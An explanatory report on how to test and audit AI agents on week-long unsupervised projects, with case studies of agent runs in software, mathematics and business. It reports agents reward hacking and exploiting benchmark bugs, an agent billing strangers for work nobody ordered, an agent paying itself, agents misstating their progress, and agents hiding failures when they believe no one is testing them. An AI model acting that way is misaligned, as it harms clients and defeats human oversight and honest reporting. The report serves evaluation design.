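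Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, gives a different reason to expect trouble with long projects. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, its chance of success halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, called its half-life. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the project, but the agent's cost per success rises exponentially:

cost per success = r · t · 2^(t / h)

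Here r is the agent's price per hour of human work, t is the length of the project and h is the half-life. Take an agent that costs $5 an hour and has a half-life of 10 hours. A 40-hour attempt costs $200 and succeeds one time in 16, so each success costs $3,200. A person paid $50 an hour would cost $2,000. Halving the agent's price lowers its cost per success to $1,600, while doubling its half-life lowers it to $800. Each further halving of the price adds only 10 hours to the longest project on which the agent is cheaper than the person. Stakenborg therefore expects reliability to matter far more than price.

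The exponential rise in cost depends on success rates falling that steeply with task length, and the evidence that they do is mixed. On the kind of curve METR fits, an agent with a 10-hour horizon might succeed at 40-hour tasks 23% of the time instead of 6%, so each success would cost about $860. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates didn't fall with task length.

### Does more money keep helping?

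METR (2026) tested this in July by measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people give better value than an agent. The agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

METR made six expensive agent runs, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. The expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, then fell behind what people would have achieved with the same money.

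Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have understated the cost by a factor of three to ten. METR blames this partly on its scaffold, which gave the agents constant access to powerful chips. A more efficient scaffold would cut costs, but METR doubts it would change the expenditure horizons much.

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement picks those first, leaving few for a second run. On work like this, even an unlimited budget produces limited gains, so repeated runs are less of a threat to a demonstration than they are where each attempt has a fresh chance of satisfying the client.

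At $150 an hour, $3,000 buys 20 hours of human work, or half a week. METR warns that this conversion is awkward when most of the money goes on experiments, and people had already spent years improving the methods that the agents were trying to beat. Stronger models have also come out since July. METR expects that the returns from agents will eventually fall no faster than the returns from people, and then no budget will be large enough to make people the better value.

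## Who should run the test, and how can others check it?

Someone other than the customer has to check what the agent did, and that person needs good records and the freedom to publish what they find. A bicycle shop's owner could accept the booking system, pay half what a freelancer charges, and still be wrong about what the agent did, because the owner sees only the finished system. The agent might have made the system pass its tests without making it work, invented a cancellation policy, or used another shop's photographs. An engineer from the company that sells the agent might also have fixed the time zones during the project without telling anyone.

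### How agents behave on long runs

Kapoor and colleagues write in their survey of open-world evaluations that reward hacking is common when agents run fully autonomously. Their only example from a long run is the experiment in which two coding agents cheated when left alone to train a model that works like a computer. They also cite agents that looked up answers or exploited bugs in benchmark tests. These cases show that reward hacking happens, but not how often in a week of work.

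The other runs in the survey don't settle the question, because often the only accounts come from the people who ran them. In one, an OpenAI employee left a Codex agent to work on a design tool for about 25 hours, and it wrote 35,000 lines of code for about $200. The write-up covers how the agent planned and checked its work but hardly assesses the finished tool. No outsider evaluated the tool either, so readers probably wouldn't know if the agent had cut corners.

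Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial with much fuller records. The lab designed the trial, ran it and wrote it up itself, but published a record of everything the agents did. Seven agents, each running on a different company's model, had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each had $300, a computer, an email address, a bank account and a way to take card payments.

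The agents earned nothing from customers. Together they sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers $12,431. Nearly all of the billing came from an agent running on Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It sent 50 invoices for work that nobody had ordered and that it hadn't done. Its recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate way to sell. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, paid itself $5.

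If the lab had published only one number, readers would have needed the logs to see what was wrong with it. The lab could have accurately reported that the Qwen agent had invoiced $12,350 after three days, or that the Grok agent had received money for its first sale.

The trial is weaker evidence of how an agent would treat the bicycle shop. The agents were given a target but no limits, there was no client to satisfy, and each model had one attempt. Staff also stopped two runs, and both would count as failures in a test of unsupervised work. They stopped the Qwen agent after people wrote in to complain about spam. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second AI system monitor the run and flag problems as they happen. A monitor like this might have caught the invoices sooner.

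### Who found the enzyme?

Undisclosed human work can be harder to find than a false invoice because people may have done it before the run began. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude agents, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system's layout resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but its function is still unknown.

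About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. Anthropic says its people only wrote the initial prompt and did the laboratory work afterwards.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the agents were. Mestre had used Claude extensively and kept unpublished analyses and dissertation drafts in a private account. Mestre told CNN that the agents' result "is essentially the same finding". The Copenhagen team had been studying these enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and thinks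 the search more likely relied on much more human direction and existing knowledge than Anthropic's account suggests.

In a New York Times report, reprinted by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. If so, Mestre's files never reached the agents. But Mestre thinks it more likely that expert scientists knew where to look and pointed the agents there, and Anthropic's response doesn't address that. Recul quotes another biologist, Ilya Finkelstein, who noted that four of the six people behind the research paper are senior molecular biologists. They could have steered the search, though their expertise doesn't show that they did.

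*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, relies on transcripts of the agents' sessions. According to the paper, these show that Claude noticed the unusual repeats by examining the DNA directly. Complete transcripts would be good evidence that nobody pointed out the repeats during the search, but they wouldn't show how many prompts the team had tried before or why it chose this type of enzyme. If scientists decided which of the 20 reports to follow up, that choice was also a human checkpoint.

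Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing the prompt and its earlier drafts, the number of previous searches, and a record of who chose among the reports. Outsiders can't check the statement about training data without access to the data. With Mestre's permission, an independent evaluator could search the data for distinctive passages from the dissertation and publish only whether it found them.

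A demonstration of unsupervised work should be judged by how much of the thinking people did for the agents, whether or not Mestre's team was first. Two groups can make the same discovery independently, so agents that find something another group has found but not published have still discovered it.

### Who should keep the records?

The company that sells the agent shouldn't run the test, because it has too much to gain from a good result. An independent evaluator should choose the projects, run the agent on its own machines and keep the records. Ideally, the evaluator would also buy access through an ordinary customer account, without telling the company which one, so that the company can't supply a special version of the model or have an engineer step in.

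Each kind of deception calls for a different check:

| What might have happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent met the measure without doing the job | An expert compares the log with the delivered work |
| The agent invented facts | Someone checks the facts in the delivery against the client's records |
| The agent broke the law or a platform's rules | The log includes every message, payment and download |
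| A person did some of the work | Someone compares logins and messages with the published intervention record |
| Someone edited the log afterwards | The evaluator published codes during the run that fix its contents |
| The company wanted to bury a bad result | The evaluator has a contractual right to publish |

The intervention record depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, but comparing it with the computer's own login record reveals omissions. If an engineer logged in at 11 p.m. on Tuesday and the intervention record has no entry for that time, someone has to explain the missing entry.

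The codes are cryptographic hashes, like those that can fix a project brief before a test. The evaluator's computer calculates one for each log entry, using both the entry and the previous code:

code(n) = H(entry(n), code(n − 1))

H is the hash function. If someone changes an entry from Monday, every later code changes. The evaluator publishes the latest code every hour, so nobody can rewrite Monday's log on Friday without contradicting codes that other people already have. The codes don't prove that the computer recorded everything, which is another reason for the evaluator to control the computer.

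The agent's own notes can make a long run easier to follow. In *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on AI research tasks for 2 to 12 hours, saved a version after every round and kept a journal of their experiments. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same final score, but the saved versions showed that GPT-5.5 was better at turning ideas into working code, while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks. A journal can't replace the automatic log, though, because agents sometimes misrepresent their own progress.

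### Who reads a week of logs?

In three days, the seven agents at Bottleneck Labs wrote 7.2 million tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need 360 hours to read it all. That is about 51 hours per agent, which is more than a working week, and it doesn't include looking at the files the agents produced.

Kapoor and colleagues report that the log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and warn that no reading is guaranteed to find every problem. In CRUX #1, the invented phone number was visible only in the logs. Software can search for suspicious passages, but people still have to decide what those passages mean and consider what the search might have missed.

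Two people who read the same log separately can estimate how many problems they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish:

total problems ≈ (found by A · found by B) / found by both

Suppose one reader finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's problems, so those 10 are probably about half of all the problems, which puts the total at about 20. Together the readers found 16, so they missed about four. They probably missed more than that, because both readers tend to find the obvious problems and overlook the subtle ones.

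Publishing the logs lets many more people examine the run. Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of CRUX #1 for this reason. Others can't repeat that run exactly, but they can check the team's conclusions against the logs and look for things the team didn't. The bicycle shop's log would include customers' names and phone numbers, which the evaluator would have to remove before publication. The company that made the agent shouldn't do this, because it could also remove embarrassing passages.

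### When the evidence stays secret

Some tests need the developer's cooperation, for instance because the model isn't yet public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot this way, but that readers may get to see little of it. The assessment was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but the terms of access would raise the same problems in a test of week-long projects.

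METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

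Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow progress down.

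Private access is still useful when the evaluator can criticise the company in public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

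An outside reader can also catch simpler mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think the evidence in the report established this.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it used free tokens. METR says on its website that AI companies have also given it access and tokens for its evaluations and other research. An evaluator that will need a company's cooperation again has a reason to go easy on it. METR's criticisms suggest that this incentive hasn't silenced it, but outsiders can't see what an evaluator decides to leave out.

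Other companies besides Anthropic have worked with outside assessors. METR says it has partnered with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot assessments of the risks from advanced AI. Any such assessment should state what the company let the assessor examine and publish, because an assessor who never examined long unsupervised runs can't be expected to report problems with them.

A test of week-long projects can avoid most of this secrecy by using a public version of the agent and projects from ordinary clients. A booking system, for example, contains nothing that would help a rival AI company. At $150 an attempt, an evaluator might not need free tokens. A company that demonstrates its agent on its own unreleased research will probably have to redact much of the evidence, which would make the demonstration less convincing.

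### Does it matter if the agent knows it is being tested?

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and may change their behaviour in response (researchers call this evaluation awareness). In CRUX #1, Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, partly because a capable model might guess anyway and future agents could read published descriptions of their tests. They also argued that awareness mainly threatens tests of a model's intentions. In a test of ability, success shows that the agent can do the task whether or not it knew about the test.

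If an agent builds a working booking system without help, that shows it has the skill, even if it knew about the test, because knowing about a test doesn't give it the skill. A failure is weaker evidence that the agent lacks the ability if it suspected a test, because it might have held back.

Reliability and substitution are different, because they are claims about what clients will get when nobody is testing. An agent might check its work more carefully during an evaluation, or be more honest about its failures. Suppose that it fails on 30% of projects whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In a test it admits 90% of those failures, but in ordinary use only half:

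| | In a test | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 70% | 70% |
| Fails and says so | 27% | 15% |
| Fails and hides it | 3% | 15% |

The agent is equally capable in both columns, so a test of ability would be accurate. But the shop's owner would be five times as likely to receive a faulty system that the agent claimed was finished. If clients miss some of those faults, the apparent success rate would be higher in ordinary use than in the test.

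These numbers are invented, but an evaluator could measure the real ones by telling the agent about the test on only a random half of the projects and comparing how often it hid a failure in each half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 15%, the evaluator would need about 90 projects in each half. If the agent often guesses that it is in a test without being told, the measured difference will be too small. The log may show the agent questioning whether the job is real, but an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

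It is harder for an agent to guess whether it is being tested when the clients are real, since the job is the same whether or not someone is studying it. The best check may therefore be to audit ordinary work after the agent is on sale. Clients would agree in advance to let an evaluator examine a few of their completed projects, chosen at random, and the agent could not know which ones.

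## Which runs so far come closest, and where do they fall short?

No audit of that kind seems to exist yet for week-long work. The best public evidence comes from runs that AI companies and researchers set up to see how far agents could get. Several cover far more than a week of human labour, but nearly all are in software or mathematics, where a computer could check the work as the agents did it.

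### Two programs built from a short brief

The C compiler that divided enthusiasts and critics began as a stress test. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that earlier Claude models had been tried on the same project. Claude Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. In early 2026, Carlini gave the project to 16 agents running on Opus 4.6.

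Carlini asked the agents to write an optimising compiler from scratch that was compatible with the widely used GCC compiler and could compile the core of the Linux operating system. He specified some of the internal design but not how to carry it out. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access. No agent was in charge, so each one picked whatever problem seemed most obvious and wrote a short file so that the others wouldn't work on it too.

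The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The tokens cost just under $20,000, which Carlini calls a fraction of what it would have cost to do the job personally. At $150 an hour, $20,000 buys about 133 hours, so the project would have taken a person more than three working weeks.

A client could still fairly reject the result. The brief asked for an optimising compiler, but the compiler's programs are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations off. The agents also couldn't make one part of the start-up code for x86 processors small enough for Linux, so GCC compiles that part instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the faults but had limited success, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing features. More time or money might therefore not have produced a finished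 compiler.

The "almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair, because Carlini corrected the agents' work, though by changing the tests instead of the compiler. Carlini watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux, Carlini wrote a program that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only the rest with the agents' compiler. The program let each agent look for a different bug, but a stranger to the project couldn't have written it.

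*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. He concluded more broadly that AI automates the implementation of software, which makes design and stewardship more important. The run fits that description, since the agents wrote the code while Carlini kept working out how to tell whether it was right.

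Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, tried an even larger project. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code.

Cursor first gave its agents equal status and a shared list of tasks, but 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three because they held on to tasks for too long. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided the agents into planners that create tasks and workers that carry them out, with a judge agent deciding after each cycle whether to continue.

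The browser's quality is hard to judge because Lin links to the source code and shows a screenshot but gives no test results. Lin also doesn't report the cost or what people did during the week. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", though he thought it better than anything earlier models could have built. The browser still arrived sooner than some people expected. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) recalls that only days earlier he had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029.

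Lin says Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens. Carlini's run cost about $9 per million tokens, and at that price each trillion would cost about $9 million. The true cost may be far lower, because Cursor used different models and AI companies charge much less for text that a model has already processed.

A smaller job in the same post is closer to the bicycle shop's booking system. An agent made the video rendering in one of Cursor's upcoming products 25 times faster and added smooth zooming and panning that follows the mouse pointer. The smoothness of an animation is partly a matter of taste. Cursor needed the feature and merged the code, which is the nearest thing to a client's acceptance in any of these runs. But Lin doesn't say how long a person would have needed, or whether anyone corrected the agent along the way.

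### Copying a program without seeing its code

The cleanest evidence of unsupervised work comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR. An agent has to recreate an entire program without seeing the original code. It can run the original on any input and see the output, and it gets the documentation and some example tests, but it has no internet access.

To solve a task, the new program has to match the original's output exactly on every test, and about a third of the tests are hidden from the agent. The agent's code is scored on a separate system where the original program isn't available to copy. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none managed to do so with the current scaffold.

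One of the 25 programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $4,000 to $34,000 at $50 an hour. The agent would be cheaper even if it needed ten attempts, since software checks the results at almost no cost. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though few clients would mind.

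Another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600, but the agent presumably didn't complete the task. The task was one of the largest, and The Decoder reports that no model tested completed those.

The Decoder reports overall solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Agents that failed typically passed at least 90% of the tests. That is impressive, but it doesn't mean their work was 90% finished, since a booking system could pass nine tests in ten and still lose appointments.

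Agents may also have seen the original code in training, because most of the programs are public. Epoch AI looked for signs of memorisation and found that agents solved several programs without such signs and failed some that had them. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the success, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

MirrorCode's more basic limitation as a test of week-long projects is that it isn't open-ended. The agent decides how to organise the code, but the original program fully determines what the code should do. In the bicycle shop example, this would be like the shop already having a booking system that met all its needs and asking for an exact copy.

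### Mathematics that would take people years

Two mathematical runs in August and September 2026 were much larger. One turned a known proof into a form a computer can check, and the other produced a new proof.

#### Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Rewriting it in Lean means spelling out every step that mathematicians normally skip, as well as much of the earlier work the proof relies on. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to do this since 2024.

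Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August. They wrote about 13 million lines and proved 29,511 theorems that the final result depends on. People gave the agents a one-line statement of the goal and wrote no other mathematics or Lean code.

Anthropic quotes Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, telling the agents that one topic "sounds high priority" and that they should finish another soon. A strict judge would count this as changing the plan, since a stranger to the project wouldn't know which topics mattered. The comments seem too slight to explain the agents' success, but nobody can say how long the work would have taken without them.

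The work done before the run matters more. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which theorems depend on which. About 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. The agents also adapted 106 files from projects that people had already worked on. So the 11-day run built on earlier attempts and existing work, and the team used some of what it learned from the failures to design the scaffold.

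Outsiders can check the proof itself. Buzzard compiled it, ran the standard checking tool, and inspected roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, in case the agents had exploited a flaw in Lean. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely.

The Next Web also estimated that the agents' output, about six billion tokens, would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. That is less than Buzzard's grant of £1 million over five years, but the agents delivered only the part of the funded work that a computer can check, not the parts meant for people. Those parts are getting foundational number theory into Mathlib, the library that Lean users share, and producing a document that helps people explore the modern proof. Mathlib can't take any of the agents' 13 million lines as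 things stand, partly because its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code.

In November, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, had repeated the formalisation in 30 hours. This makes it unlikely that the first success was a fluke, but it doesn't show much about how the same agents would do on a different theorem.

#### The Navier–Stokes equations

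The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started, and another model took 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. If all 10,000 had run from start to finish, they would have logged 880,000 hours, or about 440 human working years. That is not a plausible estimate of how long a mathematician would need, which is another reason not to measure a project by how long agents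 run.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its Astra model. The 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

OpenAI's staff steered the work throughout. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that ask for a proof and others the versions that ask for a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about the simpler Euler equations, staff decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other Millennium problems, and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.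 They also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

OpenAI says these later prompts drew on the agents' own results, so people may have added little mathematics. But people still repeatedly judged what was worth pursuing, which is a large part of research. The run therefore shows what agents and a team of experts can achieve together in four days. It doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI cut short its attempts on the other problems.

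#### Who deserves the credit?

OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised the rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had been working on related problems with several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and announced their results about 12 hours before OpenAI did. OpenAI accepts that the pair solved one version of the Euler problem first.

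According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Buckmaster's statement suggests that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to the pair's work. OpenAI denies that either saw it before its release, and points out that the two proofs differ significantly. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. As with the enzyme that Claude agents found, outsiders can't settle this without access to the training data.

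Both teams also relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

The dispute matters a great deal for who gets credit, but less for whether agents can work unsupervised. Even by OpenAI's account, people redirected the agents several times. And if Buckmaster's suspicions are justified, the agents would still have had to get from the pair's results to a complete proof for a harder set of equations.

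### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern sounds closer to ordinary employment. But the longest tasks OpenAI mentions would take a person "a few days" (24 hours of work, if that means three eight-hour days), so even taken at face value, the claim falls somewhat short of a week. The intern also works under human direction rather than unsupervised.

The agents often need that direction. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs needed at least one intervention. It also says that agents need more steering as jobs become more complex, so jobs lasting a few days probably needed it even more often. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of what the agents write.

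OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each job had succeeded, and excluded jobs whose outcome was uncertain. This avoids guessing, but open-ended jobs are the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the published success rates are probably weighted towards work that is easy to check.

The claim can still be true, because OpenAI carefully chose the word "intern", and an intern may need direction. To support a stronger claim, OpenAI would need to publish a list of the longer tasks, with how many the agents attempted and how many they finished alone.

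### What the autumn's announcements add

Anthropic's November launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 presented several candidates for the strongest run so far. Anthropic says the models helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, answered two open questions about black holes, and designed three working electronic devices. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that Fable 5.2 also built an operating system from scratch.

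The electronic devices are the most interesting of these for open-ended work. Designing a device involves many choices that the brief leaves open, and a working device is harder to fake than a passing test result. But a device that switches on may still be awkward to use or expensive to make, and Anthropic doesn't say in its summary how long the designs took or what people contributed. The word "helped" suggests that engineers were closely involved in the migrations. For now these projects are good candidates for a proper test, and the Fermat proof remains the best-documented long run by Anthropic's agents.

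### The runs against the criteria

The table's MirrorCode column covers gotree, except for the entries on choice and repetition, which describe the whole benchmark. The last column covers a general claim, because OpenAI hasn't presented the intern's work as a single run.

| | C compiler | Cursor's browser | MirrorCode | Fermat | Navier–Stokes | Research intern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A week of human work** | Yes, several | Yes, probably months | Yes, an estimated 2 to 17 | Yes, years | Yes, probably years | A few days |
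| **Open-ended** | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No, well-defined tasks |
| **Accepted by a client** | Not reported | Not reported | No client | No client | No client | Not reported |
| **No intervention** | No | Not reported | Yes | No, but few comments | No | No |
| **Chosen in advance** | Yes, but not publicly | Not reported | Yes | Yes, but not publicly | No, staff narrowed the list | Not reported |
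| **Repeated** | With earlier models | Not reported | Three attempts per task | By a newer model | Not reported | Many different jobs |
| **Costed** | Just under $20,000 | Tokens only | $251 | Tokens only | Millions of dollars | Not per task |
| **Independently checked** | Code reviewed | Code published | Yes | Proof yes, human role no | Proof yes, human role no | Not reported |

MirrorCode comes closest, but it is one of the least open-ended runs. The compiler and browser projects left more to the agents, but Carlini corrected the work on the compiler, and Cursor gives too little information to tell whether anyone did the same for the browser. CRUX #1's breathing app was too small a project, and Jarred Sumner supervised the Bun port throughout.

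No column has a "yes" for acceptance. Nearly all these runs were experiments, so no client had ordered a compiler or a browser and had to decide whether to pay for it.

### Does this carry over to work that no test can judge?

The mathematical runs show that agents can sustain long work. The Fermat project would have taken people years, and its parts built on each other, so a false statement near the bottom of the dependency tree could have wasted all the work above it.

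Dozens of agents shared the work and kept starting afresh, but if the scaffold keeps the project coherent without human help, the client gets the same result as if one agent had sustained it throughout. A company that delivers a project also relies on many people and a shared set of records. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents stay coherent over long coding tasks when the scaffold is good, but also noted that human intervention often decides whether a run succeeds.

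People disagree about whether success of this kind is evidence about the bicycle shop. Those who think it is can point out that Lean couldn't judge much of the Fermat work. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that a theorem is worth proving or that an unproved statement is true. The agents had to decide which of thousands of intermediate statements to aim for, and they usually had other agents check a statement before any agent worked on it. On the last day, one reviewing agent passed a false statement, but another found a counterexample before any agent had tried to prove it.

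The agents were also careful about what they told people. When someone on the team asked excitedly whether the theorem was finished, an agent explained that the platform had checked each piece separately but that a complete recheck was still to come. The published excerpts may flatter the agents, though, because Claude chose most of them.

The opposing view is that Lean did much more than confirm the result at the end. It rejected bad proofs throughout the run, so that errors couldn't accumulate. Suppose an agent had to prove 29,511 theorems with no checker and got each one right 99.99% of the time. The chance that all of them were right would be:

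0.9999^29,511 ≈ 5%

An agent with a perfect checker can be wrong most of the time and still succeed if it keeps trying. Getting things right when nothing signals a mistake is a very different ability. Carlini found that the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect, and warned that it is easy to assume the job is done when tests pass, although it rarely is.

Agents have done much worse in some settings without such a check. Bottleneck Labs told seven agents to make money for three days, with no check on their work until a customer paid. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Together they lost nearly $3,200, mostly on the cost of running the models.

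Both sides are partly right. A booking system has perhaps ten stages rather than 29,511, so an agent can be far less reliable at each one. At 99% reliability per stage, it would get all ten right about 90% of the time without any checker. Fable 5.2 also scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which shows that agents can already satisfy a grader on many jobs that have no automatic test, though most of those jobs are much shorter than a week. The mathematical runs make it less likely that an agent would fail at the bicycle shop because of the project's length alone. They give little reason to expect that it would notice that the screen is too slow for a busy counter, because working in Lean involves nothing like serving impatient customers.

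An evaluator could measure how much the proof checker contributes by comparing agents with and without it. Two groups of agents would formalise the same theorems, each about a week's work for a person. One group could use Lean throughout, while the other would rely on its own reviews and submit the proof once, at the end. Lean rejects a file for a single typing error, so counting the remaining mathematical mistakes would be fairer than checking whether the whole file passed. If the second group left only a few, its success would be much better evidence of how agents would perform on work that has no such checker.
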